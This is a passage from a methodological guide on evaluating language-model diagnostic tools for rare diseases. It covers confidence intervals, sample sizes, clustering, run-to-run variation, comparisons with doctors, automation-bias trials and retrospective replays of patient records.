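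The report should give the full counts, the likelihood ratios, and the predictive values across the prevalences that users are likely to meet, as in the table for RareAlert. A clinic can estimate its own prevalence from its referral log. The invented genetics clinic described earlier had 380 patients, 160 with a confirmed rare disease and 160 undiagnosed, so its prevalence is between 42% and 84%. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a flag for "some rare disease" would be right at least 85% of the time there. The geneticists would learn little from it, since they already suspect a rare disease in everyone they see. They would do better to choose a model by how often the diseases it names are correct.

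## Deciding how many cases are needed and reporting uncertainty

Suppose a model lists the correct disease for 31 of 40 patients, a sensitivity of 77.5%. Another 40 patients from the same clinic could easily have given 70% or 85%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Researchers should estimate the width of the interval before they start, while they can still recruit more patients.

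### Patients with the disease

The interval in most introductory textbooks is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n the number of patients. It gives 65% to 90% here. But if the model had been right for all 40 patients, the interval would have had no width at all, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried this method on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval:

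(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

For 31 of 40, it runs from about 62% to 88%. For 40 of 40, it runs from 91% to 100%.

The simpler formula n = z² × p(1 − p)/w², where w is the acceptable margin of error, is close enough for planning. If researchers expect a sensitivity of 80% and want to know it to within 10 percentage points, they need 62 patients with the disease. To halve the margin to 5 points, they need 246 patients.

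The same formula, with the expected specificity as p, gives the number of people needed without the disease. A study that enrols everyone who arrives must be large enough to supply both groups. For example, *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* describes a study in Mozambique whose planners expected a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 74% and a prevalence of 25%. They needed at least 192 participants, about 48 of them with scabies. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 48 patients would have required 4,800 participants, which is one reason to sample the two groups separately.

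For a study meant to show that a model is good enough, *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* recommends setting minimums for sensitivity and specificity in advance and counting the study as a success only if the model exceeds both. The result of 31 out of 40 would not show that sensitivity exceeds 70%, because the interval extends down to 62%. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the study needs about 200 patients with the disease to have a 90% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 70%. If the study also has a 90% chance of showing that specificity exceeds its minimum, the chance of succeeding on both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

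### People without the disease

Software that flags possible rare diseases needs a false-alarm rate so low that there may be no false alarms in a study. In that case, the rule of three says that if there were n controls, the true rate is probably below 3/n. This is because if the true rate were p, the chance of no false alarms would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

If a model raises no false alarms in 3,000 controls, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 0.1%, which corresponds to a specificity of at least 99.9%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is nearer 3.7 divided by the number of controls, or about 0.12% here. A single false alarm would raise the one-sided limit to about 0.16%.

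Even 3,000 controls may be too few for a disease that affects one person in a million, because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every true case. The median MendelScan algorithm raises 34 false alarms per million, and showing that a program matches it would take about 88,000 controls without a false alarm. Each control must be a different person, because a program tends to make the same mistake on several notes about one person.

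### Clustering

These formulas assume that every case is independent, but a model that recognises one patient with Marfan syndrome will probably recognise the next. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two cases of the same disease are no more alike in outcome than any other two, and 1 if the model always gets either all or none of a disease's cases right. With m cases per disease,

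design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of cases = number of cases / design effect

The benchmark of Reese and colleagues has 5,213 cases of 378 diseases, or 13.8 per disease. If we assume that ρ is 0.3 and that every disease has the same number of cases, the design effect is 1 + 12.8 × 0.3, or about 4.8. The benchmark then holds as much information as roughly 1,080 independent cases. The interval around o1-preview's top-1 recall of 23.6% widens from about ±1.2 points to ±2.5, which is still much smaller than Exomiser's 12-point lead. The effective number of cases is lower if some diseases have more cases than others, and falls to about 580 if the standard deviation of the number of cases per disease equals the average.

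Researchers can also measure the effect of clustering without assuming a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for standard errors that uses the similarity observed within each cluster. On three language-model tests with related questions, these standard errors were 1.1 to 3 times as large as the ordinary ones.

Researchers can also resample whole diseases. A program draws 378 diseases at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculates recall over all their cases. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Resampling the benchmark's 726 publications would account for similarities between patients described in the same paper, but it would treat two papers on the same disease as independent. Researchers who are unsure which to resample should choose the larger grouping, which is usually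 the disease.

Neither method is reliable with few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Clustered standard errors should be adequate for 378 diseases, but not for the 27 Xijing Hospital patients in the study by Chen and colleagues, because those patients had only 10 diseases between them.

### Averaging over cases or over diseases

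When some diseases have many more cases than others, a model's score depends on whether researchers average over cases or over diseases. For example, a benchmark might have 80 cases of one disease and 5 of each of four others.

| | Disease 1 (80 cases) | Diseases 2 to 5 (5 cases each) | Average over cases | Average over diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 right (75%) | 1 right for each (20%) | 64% | 31% |
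| Model B | 44 right (55%) | 3 right for each (60%) | 56% | 59% |

Model A scores 8 points higher on one average and 28 points lower on the other. The average over cases estimates how often the model will be right about the next patient, provided that the clinic sees the same mix of diseases as the benchmark. The average over diseases shows how well the model covers the range of diseases, so it suits a claim such as "this model can diagnose a wide range of rare diseases". A clinic with a different mix should replace both with an average that weights the recall for each disease, or each disease group, by how many such patients the clinic sees.

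How results are averaged across sets of cases can change which model scores higher. Zhao and colleagues gave seven sets equal weight, and by that average DeepRare scored slightly higher with GPT-4o as its central model (55.6%) than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54.7%). When every case is given equal weight instead, DeepRare scores higher with Claude (41.8%) than with GPT-4o (39.6%).

### Variation between runs

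A language model can give different answers to the same case because it usually picks each word partly at random. Researchers should run every case several times with identical settings and report the average score. They should also report how often the top diagnosis changes between runs, since a doctor will usually see only one run.

Suppose a model is right in all five runs for 50 of 100 patients, in none for 30, and in about half for the other 20. Its average recall is about 60%, and its answer changes between runs for at least a fifth of patients. Counting a patient as a success if any run was right would raise recall to 70%, but a doctor could achieve that only by running the model five times and recognizing the right answer whenever it appeared. If a hospital plans to combine five runs by majority vote, the vote is part of the index test and the study should score its result.

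Repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few patients. Chen and colleagues report RaDaR's top-5 recall on 211 patients from Peking Union Medical College Hospital as 66.92% ± 0.35. The 0.35 is a standard error over ten runs on the same patients, so it reflects only the variation between runs. As an estimate of recall on new patients, 66.92% has a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 73%.

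Picking the best run inflates the result. The ten runs must have had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points (0.35 × √10), so the best would typically score 1.7 points above the average. The inflation would be larger with fewer patients. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, to get steadier scores. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour and can shift its accuracy, so it makes sense only if the hospital will use the same setting.

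### Comparing two systems

When two systems diagnose the same patients, the cases on which both succeed or both fail don't help to show which is better. The evidence lies in the discordant cases, where only one is right. In the invented comparison of 200 patients earlier, only the language model was right for 40 and only Exomiser for 25. The model led by 15 patients, or 7.5 points. With b and c as the two discordant counts,

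standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 4.0 points and a 95% interval from −0.3 to 15.3 points. The interval barely includes zero, so the model's lead could be due to chance. Treating the two results as if they came from different patients would give a wider interval, from −2.3 to 17.3 points. Pairing usually narrows the interval because the same patients tend to be hard for both systems.

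The discordant share also determines the size of the study. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level,

n ≈ 7.85 × (discordant share − d²) / d²

With a discordant share of 32.5% and a difference of 7.5 points, the study needs about 450 patients, not 200. If several patients have the same disease, researchers should multiply this number by a design effect, calculated from the differences between the systems rather than from either system's own results. The discordant share is hard to guess, so a pilot study is worthwhile.

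This method casts doubt on some published rankings. RaDaR led gpt-oss-120b by 4.8 points on 211 patients at Peking Union. That gap is much larger than the run-to-run errors of 0.35 and 0.63, but its 95% interval includes zero if exactly one of the two models was right for more than about 13% of the patients. Papers that compare systems should report how many cases each system alone got right, so that readers can calculate the interval.

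### Many models, many prompts

When researchers compare several models on a small sample, the highest score tends to overstate that model's true recall. Suppose ten models each have a true recall of 60% and are tested on the same 40 patients. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 72% on average. The overestimate is smaller when the models tend to miss the same diagnoses, but it doesn't disappear. Picking the best of ten prompts for one model causes the same problem.

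Reese and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt for four of their seven language models and reported the better result for each. With 5,213 cases, picking the better result can't have raised the scores much by chance, and none of the four models came first. Zhao and colleagues tested five central models for DeepRare, and the 57.18% average they highlight is from the best one. The other four averaged between 50.4% and 55.6%, so even the worst was far ahead of the next system's 33.4%. The choice of model matters more on their smallest set, which has 40 cases, because the 78% they report there is also the best of five results.

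Researchers should choose the model and prompt on one set of cases, then test only that combination on another. If they want to test several systems at the end, they should name one main comparison and use a stricter significance threshold for the rest. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 64%. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.25%, keeps that chance below 5%.

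Researchers should record these decisions in a dated public plan before they run the models on the test cases. The plan should specify the main measure and its k, the type of average, the unit of clustering, the number of runs, the main comparison, any subgroups, and how to score missing or unreadable answers. Researchers can still run other analyses afterwards, as long as they label those results as exploratory.

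### Diseases with five known patients

If a model correctly diagnoses all five patients with a disease, the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 57% to 100%, and if it correctly diagnoses three of the five, from 23% to 88%. Three methods can help, but each measures something somewhat different.

Pooling combines related diseases into one group. Twenty metabolic diseases with five patients each provide 100 patients, and 60 correct diagnoses would give the group a recall of 60%. With a ρ of 0.3, the interval is about 46% to 73%. Researchers should take the groups from an existing classification, such as Orphanet's, because they could otherwise choose groups that raise a model's score. Recall for a single disease may be much lower than recall for its group.

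A hierarchical model estimates each disease's recall separately but pulls it towards the average of all the diseases. The pull is strongest for diseases with few patients. In a simple version,

estimated recall = (correct cases + d × average recall) / (cases + d)

where d is larger when the diseases are more alike. A ρ of 0.3 corresponds to a d of about 2.3. If average recall is 40%, a disease with five out of five correct gets an estimate of 81%, and one with none correct gets 13%. These are more sensible than 100% and 0%, but the first still has a standard deviation of about 14 points. The method also assumes that nothing marks the disease out as unusually easy or hard. Bowyer and colleagues found that a model of this kind was the only method they tried that gave reliable intervals for overall accuracy on small clustered tests.

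Collecting cases from many hospitals is the only one of the three methods that adds evidence about the disease itself. Twenty centres with two patients each would provide 40 cases. The centres need to use the same model version and the same rule for freezing records. They also need to check for duplicates, because patients with very rare diseases often visit several centres. If only five patients are known worldwide, the best report describes what the model did for each.

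A summary across many diseases can also be misleading when each disease has few cases. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare had a top-1 recall above 80% for 31.8% of the diseases with ten or fewer test cases, compared with 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3. But their largest set has 2,283 cases for 2,150 diseases, so most of its diseases have only one case. Recall for a single case is either 0% or 100%, so a model with a 32% chance of diagnosing any patient correctly would exceed 80% recall for about 32% of such diseases. The comparison is reasonable evidence that DeepRare covers more diseases than DeepSeek-V3, but it does not show that DeepRare is reliable for nearly a third of these diseases.

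Five patients are too few to show that a model detects a particular disease reliably, that a negative answer rules the disease out, or that a new version diagnoses it better. They are also too few to rank two diseases by how well the model detects them, since a difference between five out of five and two out of five could easily be chance. Showing a sensitivity of at least 80% takes 14 patients with no misses, and showing at least 90% takes 29, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

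## Comparing the model with doctors and testing doctors who use it

Whether a model diagnoses better than doctors and whether doctors diagnose better with the model are separate questions, and the answer to either can be yes without the other. To test the first, researchers give the same cases to the model and to doctors who can't use it. To test the second, they compare doctors who have the model with doctors who don't.

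Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors with and without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A hospital that bought the model expecting a 16-point improvement might have gained only about two points. GPT-4 is an old model now, but any model can score well alone and still help doctors little if they overlook or reject its correct suggestions. A model that is less accurate than specialists may still help them by reminding them of a disease they had forgotten.

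### Models against doctors

Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare, their tool-using system, with five doctors who each had at least ten years' experience with rare diseases. They started with 200 patients from Xinhua Hospital and excluded 37 whose outpatient notes the doctors judged to contain too little information. For the other 163, DeepRare and the doctors received the same phenotype terms and nothing else. The doctors could use search engines and reference works but no AI tools. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 64.4% of patients, and the doctors did so for 54.6% on average.

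DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 105 patients, and the doctors did so for an average of 89. The gap in top-5 recall was wider (78.5% against 65.6%), but the doctors were told to list fewer than five diseases when they felt confident, so the top-1 figures are the fairer comparison. Leaving out the 37 patients probably did not create DeepRare's lead. If both sides had failed on all of them, DeepRare would still have led in top-1 recall, by 52.5% to 44.5%.

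The restriction to phenotype terms matters more, because a specialist normally reads the history, examines the patient and asks about the family. RaDaR lost about 30 points or more when it had only phenotype terms instead of full hospital records, and doctors may lose as much. The result is reasonable evidence that DeepRare interprets lists of terms better than these five doctors did, but it is little evidence about who would do better in a clinic.

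*Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gap. The researchers took 152 cases of 66 rare diseases from a Chinese case repository and removed decisive findings such as genetic results and biopsies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the correct disease among five suggestions in 78.9% of cases, compared with 26.3% for "human physicians". But the 26.3% comes from one senior kidney specialist. The researchers had recruited three, and two withdrew because the cases were so complex.

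The remaining nephrologist had to diagnose metabolic, autoimmune and neurological diseases, including phenylketonuria and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which a hospital would normally send to other specialists. The nephrologist could not think of five possible diagnoses for some cases. The published 95% interval of 20.0% to 33.6% accounts only for chance variation in the cases, and a different doctor might have scored well outside it. The study shows that a model can cover more specialties than one specialist, which few people would dispute.

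| Study | Doctors | What they saw | What they could consult | Best model | Doctors' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 rare disease specialists | Phenotype terms | Search engines and reference works | 64.4% | 54.6% |
| Ao and colleagues | 1 nephrologist | History, examination, routine laboratory results | Not stated | 78.9% | 26.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 42 orthopaedic doctors | Standardised written scenarios | Nothing | 90% | 42.2% (intermediate), 58.7% (senior) |

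The third row comes from the orthopaedic study. Li and colleagues made the doctors work from memory, though they acknowledge that doctors who suspect a rare disease would normally look things up. They also asked each model for a main diagnosis and five alternatives, but asked the doctors for a single diagnosis. Listing alternatives may have helped the models find a better main diagnosis.

Instead of recruiting doctors, researchers sometimes compare a model's answer with the diagnosis in the patient's admission record. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, explain why this can be unfair. One admission diagnosis was "left scapular lesion under investigation", although the same doctor's notes clearly considered Langerhans cell histiocytosis, the correct disease. Doctors write cautiously because other people will act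 on their words, whereas a model is not penalized for guessing. Yu and colleagues therefore declined to compare the models' diagnoses directly with the admission diagnoses.

A fair comparison should use the doctors who would otherwise diagnose the patients, give them the records and reference works they normally use, and allow the model and the doctors the same number of answers. It should also include several doctors from each specialty, with each case going to doctors in the relevant specialty.

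### RaDaR's randomised trial

Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial in January 2026 to test whether doctors do better with a model, RaDaR. They recruited 84 doctors from 28 hospitals through social media. All worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology, and those who finished had a median of four years' experience. The researchers grouped the doctors by department and experience, then randomly assigned them to use either the internet and RaDaR or the internet without any language model.

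Each doctor received five cases in their own field from a pool of 50 from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. All 50 patients had a rare disease, and each case description stopped before the diagnosis or any definitive test. The doctors first diagnosed each case without help, then reconsidered it with their group's resources. Two reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The results cover the 76 doctors who completed the task.

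| | Internet only (40 doctors) | Internet and RaDaR (36 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 21.4 percentage points higher with RaDaR (95% interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one extra correct diagnosis for every five cases. The doctors with RaDaR took no longer, so extra time doesn't explain the difference.

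The internet group is the best feature of this design. Accuracy rose by 36 points from the first answer to the second in the RaDaR group, but it also rose by 16.5 points among doctors who had only the internet and a second chance to answer. Without a comparison group, researchers might have credited the model with the entire 36-point gain.

Dropouts almost certainly don't account for the whole benefit of RaDaR. Chen and colleagues planned for 42 doctors per group. If each group started with that number, six doctors left the RaDaR group and two left the internet group. If the six had stayed and scored 28%, the same as the internet group, the difference would be about 18 percentage points. In the worst case, where the six would have got everything wrong and the two everything right, the difference would be 11 points, and the 95% interval would just include zero. Chen and colleagues should have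 reported an analysis of this kind.

The scoring leaves more doubt. The trial's lenient rule for "closely related" diagnoses could favour the RaDaR group if the model often suggests a diagnosis that is close but wrong. The paper also defines accuracy once as giving the correct final diagnosis and once as including it in a list of possibilities. If lists counted, a doctor could have scored well by copying RaDaR's suggestions without knowing which was right.

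The most serious limitation is that every patient had a rare disease, so the trial couldn't measure how often RaDaR would lead doctors to diagnose a rare disease in patients who don't have one. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, of whom five have a rare disease. With a gain of 21 percentage points, the doctor would correctly diagnose about one more of the five. If RaDaR also led the doctor to misdiagnose 2% of the other 95, it would cause about two new errors.

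The task was also very different from clinical practice, because the doctors spent about four minutes on a text that other doctors had put together and could not question or examine anybody. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a more realistic study, a randomised simulation in which the software made suggestions while doctors were still talking to a simulated patient. Only a trial in routine care can show whether patients get a diagnosis sooner.

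### Confidence in wrong answers

Chen and colleagues also asked the doctors to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Doctors in the RaDaR group gave 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses a 4 or 5, compared with 27.1% in the internet group. The RaDaR group made fewer mistakes, so these percentages have different denominators, and the effect is clearer as a share of all diagnoses.

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
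|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56 (28.0%) | 89 (49.4%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (19.5%) | 60 (33.3%) |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 105 (52.5%) | 31 (17.2%) |
| Total diagnoses | 200 | 180 |

RaDaR reduced the share of wrong answers from 72% to 51% but raised the share of confident wrong answers from about 20% to 33%. That increase could matter a great deal for rare diseases, because a doctor who is confidently wrong may stop looking, when an unsure doctor might have referred the patient or ordered a broad test such as exome sequencing. The analysis was exploratory and the trial did not record what the doctors would have done next, so the result suggests a risk but does not measure harm. Later trials should ask doctors for their next step as well as their diagnosis.

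Doctors' opinions of a model can't replace such measurements. The RaDaR group rated its resources as more helpful than the internet group rated theirs, but in the orthopaedic study, how much doctors liked the model barely correlated with how much their accuracy improved.

### Parallel, crossover and before-and-after designs

RaDaR's trial had a parallel design, in which each doctor stays in one group throughout. This design is simple, and nothing that doctors learn from the model can affect the comparison group. But doctors vary widely in skill, so the trial needs many of them. Chen and colleagues calculated that they needed 35 doctors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 points.

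In a crossover design, every doctor works both with and without the model, and half of them start with it. This lets us compare each doctor's scores with and without the model. If the correlation between a doctor's two scores were 0.5, about 18 doctors would be enough, instead of the 70 in the parallel design, although each would read twice as many cases.

A doctor who reads the same case twice may remember it, so researchers usually leave several weeks between the two readings, called a washout period. This works less well for rare diseases because striking cases are easy to remember. Doctors also keep what they learned from the model. One who has learned from it that extra toes and failing eyesight suggest Bardet-Biedl syndrome will still know it a month later.

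It is safer never to show a doctor the same case twice. Researchers can divide 40 cases into two sets that share no diseases. Half the doctors read set A with the model and set B without it, and the other half do the opposite, so every case is read both with and without the model. Doctors can still learn something general from the first set that affects how they read the second, so in each half, some should start with the model and others without it.

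Li and colleagues used a weaker before-and-after design. Forty-two doctors diagnosed 40 cases, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions and diagnosed the same cases again on the same day. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among intermediate doctors and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from diagnosing the cases a second time. They acknowledge this problem and recommend randomised or crossover trials with a washout period.

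The result can also depend on whether doctors see the model's answer before or after forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it first. In the RaDaR and orthopaedic studies, doctors committed to an answer before seeing the model's, so the results may understate over-reliance in a hospital where suggestions appear as soon as a doctor opens the record. A trial should show the model's answer at the same point in the doctor's work as the hospital plans to.

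The result also depends on which doctors are tested. Yu and colleagues gave 28 doctors five cases each of rare blood diseases. Doctors at the postresidency level and attending doctors from outside haematology improved after seeing a list of ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, while attending and consultant haematologists did not improve significantly. With only seven doctors at each of four levels of experience, the study could easily have missed a useful gain among the haematologists. Still, doctors who already know the diseases have less to gain, so a result from general doctors does not justify buying a model for a specialist clinic.

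### Treating both doctors and cases as samples

A hospital wants to know how a model would help its own doctors with its future patients. The doctors and the cases in a trial are both samples, and each adds uncertainty. When every doctor reads every case in both conditions, the approximate formula is

(standard error of the benefit)² = D²/doctors + C²/cases + E²/(doctors × cases)

D is the standard deviation of the benefit across doctors, C is its standard deviation across cases, and E is the remaining random variation. Suppose these are 10, 30 and 50 percentage points. With 42 doctors and 40 cases, the standard error is 5.1 points. Doubling the number of doctors reduces it only to 4.9, but doubling the number of cases reduces it to 3.8. The benefit is likely to vary a lot between cases, because a model helps most with diseases that it can identify and the doctor can't.

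Chen and colleagues used a t-test to compare the doctors' average scores, which accounts for variation between doctors but not for the uncertainty from sampling only 50 cases. If RaDaR's benefit varied between cases with a standard deviation of 40 points, the choice of cases would add a standard error of 40/√50, or 5.7 points. The 95% interval for the average benefit would widen from 11–32 points to roughly 6–36, which is still above zero.

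Li and colleagues went further and used a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much results vary between doctors and between cases. Their regression allowed some cases to be harder than others, but it did not allow the benefit of Claude's advice to vary separately from case to case. That benefit must have varied, because Claude was right about 36 of the diseases and wrong about four. A better analysis would include this variation or repeatedly resample both doctors and cases.

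The same problem affects comparisons between models and doctors. Suppose the five doctors who competed with DeepRare had scored 42%, 48%, 55%, 61% and 67%. Their average would be the reported 54.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the average of all such doctors would run from about 42% to 67%, which includes DeepRare's 64.4%. One of the five would also have beaten DeepRare. Papers should report each doctor's score so that readers can calculate this interval.

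### Measuring harm with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. To measure it, researchers need enough cases in which the advice is wrong and the doctor would otherwise have been right. Li and colleagues found that none of the 1,680 pairs of answers changed from right to wrong. This is weak evidence against automation bias, because Claude was wrong on only four cases and most doctors had misdiagnosed those four before seeing its advice.

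Researchers can create more such cases by planting errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the group offered the real recommendations and 73.3% in the group offered the altered ones.

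After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half the cases contained an error, so the effect on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. Some of the difference may come from the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice. The trial would have needed a third group, working without a model, to separate the two effects.

Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced doctors, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to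 19.8%. Real software may be wrong more or less often than the suggestions in this study, and doctors may trust it more or less as a result, so these figures don't predict the harm from any particular product.

Researchers can also count natural errors if they have enough answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA, a language model that cites its sources. The following table uses their published counts.

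| Doctor's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473, of which doctors abandoned 6 | 48, of which doctors abandoned 17 |
| Wrong | 171, of which doctors corrected 110 | 44, of which doctors corrected none |

Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when doctors had a correct answer and CORA gave a different one, they kept theirs in only 31 of 48 cases (65%). They abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong one, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may also judge its sources more generously.

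CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors did worse with CORA than if they had simply copied its answers. If they had accepted all its good advice and rejected all its bad advice, they would have reached 94%. A trial should report all three figures, since they show whether a hospital needs a better model or a better way of presenting the model's answers.

The counts can also give a rough estimate of the effect of a less accurate model. If a is the share of cases in which the model is right,

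change in accuracy = a × (net gain when it is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when it is wrong)

For CORA, the net gain was (110 − 6)/644, or 16.1%, and the loss was 17/92, or 18.5%. With a at 87.5%, this gives the observed improvement of 11.8 points. A model that was right less than about 53% of the time would make doctors worse if they responded to it in the same way. Researchers who plant more errors than a model really makes can use the same formula to correct for this, although doctors who notice many errors may become more cautious.

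The balance is different for rare diseases. Doctors in RaDaR's trial diagnosed only about 12% of cases correctly without help, so bad advice could turn few correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Bad advice is more dangerous for patients with common diseases, whom doctors usually diagnose correctly. A trial should therefore include such patients and, for some of them, add a plausible but wrong rare disease to the suggestions, such as Bardet-Biedl syndrome for a child whose obesity has an ordinary cause. The researchers would then record how many doctors abandon the correct diagnosis, how confident they are, and which tests they order.

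## Running the model on new patients before and during use

A trial with written cases can't show whether patients would get a diagnosis sooner, because nobody's care depends on the answers. The table lists four other designs that come closer to showing this, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying old records | How early the model lists the right disease | Whether a doctor would have acted on it |
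| Reanalysing unsolved cases | New diagnoses that follow from the model's suggestions | How many of them ordinary reanalysis would have found |
| Silent running on new patients | Accuracy and false alarms in the clinic itself | Whether patients benefit |
| Randomised use | The effect on diagnoses, tests and treatment | Harms too rare or too slow for the trial to detect |

### Replaying old records visit by visit

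In a replay, researchers take the record of a patient whose diagnosis is now known, cut it off after each visit in turn, and run the model on every version. Chen and colleagues did this with RaDaR for 113 patients at two Beijing hospitals, who had 545 visits in total. At each visit, RaDaR received everything recorded so far and listed up to ten diseases. The replay stopped when the doctors first recorded a suspicion of the final diagnosis or ordered a test specific to it.

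RaDaR listed the final diagnosis at an earlier visit than the doctors did for 69 patients (61%), at the same visit for 29 (26%), and not at all for 15 (13%). The average lead was 1.87 months (95% interval 0.55 to 3.21 months).

Nobody acted on the list, so this lead doesn't measure time saved. To save time, a doctor would have had to pick the right disease from up to ten names, order a test and wait for the result. At ten names per visit, RaDaR could have made 5,450 suggestions over the 545 visits, though many were presumably repeats. The replay also left out patients without a rare disease, for whom every suggestion would have been wrong.

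The design also favours the model. Because the replay ends when the doctors first suspect the disease, RaDaR could never come out behind them. Even a program that listed diseases at random would have an average lead slightly above zero. The doctors got credit only for what they wrote down or tested for, although doctors often consider a disease before they record it. The scoring was also lenient, since a list counted as correct if it strongly implied the diagnosis. At least one reviewer both dated the doctors' suspicions and scored RaDaR's lists, so one judgment could have influenced the other.

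A few patients account for much of the average. Five had leads of more than ten months, and together they contributed at least 50 of the roughly 211 months gained. Chen and colleagues also report that the lead averaged 50% of the time patients spent at these hospitals before anyone suspected the disease. They averaged each patient's own percentage, so a patient who waited two weeks counts as much as one who waited two years. Dividing the average lead by the average wait of 5.78 months instead gives 32%.

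The patients had already been ill for an average of 40 months before they reached these hospitals, so 1.87 months is about 4% of the total delay. Chen and colleagues suggest that RaDaR could help more if doctors used it earlier in that period. This is plausible, but the records would contain fewer test results at that stage. In the replay, the odds that RaDaR would switch from a wrong list to a right one rose by about 15% with each new imaging or procedure result. Some of its early successes therefore depended on tests that the doctors had already chosen well.

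A replay is better suited to comparing models with each other, because they all face the same records and the same stopping point. Chen and colleagues scored each patient as

1 − (visit at which the model first lists the disease) / (number of visits + 1)

For a patient with four visits, a model scores 0.8 if it lists the disease at the first visit and 0.2 if it lists it only at the fourth. RaDaR averaged 0.47, gpt-oss 0.41 and DeepSeek-R1 0.37. Researchers could make such a replay more informative by adding patients who turned out to have common diseases. They could also show each list to a geneticist who doesn't know the outcome and ask which tests, if any, the geneticist would order.

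Liu and colleagues ran a retrospective test on the records of a whole children's hospital. In RESCUE, language-model agents built a conventional classifier from patients' past diagnoses and applied it to 175,842 patients as their records stood on 31 December 2021. Among patients whom both the classifier and the ThinkRare rules flagged, 26.5% later had a genetic work-up, compared with 3.6% in a group with low classifier scores and no ThinkRare flag.

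That outcome measures what doctors did rather than who had a disease, so a flagged patient whom doctors overlooked counts as a false alarm, even though the software is meant to find such patients. A genetic counsellor therefore reviewed 15 patients from each group who had no later work-up, without knowing which group they came from. The counsellor judged that 12 of the 15 flagged patients (80%) needed sequencing and could be offered it. This is encouraging, but the 95% interval is wide, from 55% to 93%.

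The comparison group can't show how many patients RESCUE missed, because it was not a random sample of all unflagged patients. Results from a separate registry of sequenced patients suggest that it missed many. RESCUE found only 3.5% of the registry's 2,049 eligible patients at a strict setting that also required a ThinkRare flag.

### Reanalysing unsolved cases

Unlike a replay, reanalysis can produce a confirmed diagnosis for a real patient. A project by Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, led to 18 diagnoses among 376 unsolved cases. OpenAI gives the yield for each group of patients, and the intervals here are calculated from those counts.

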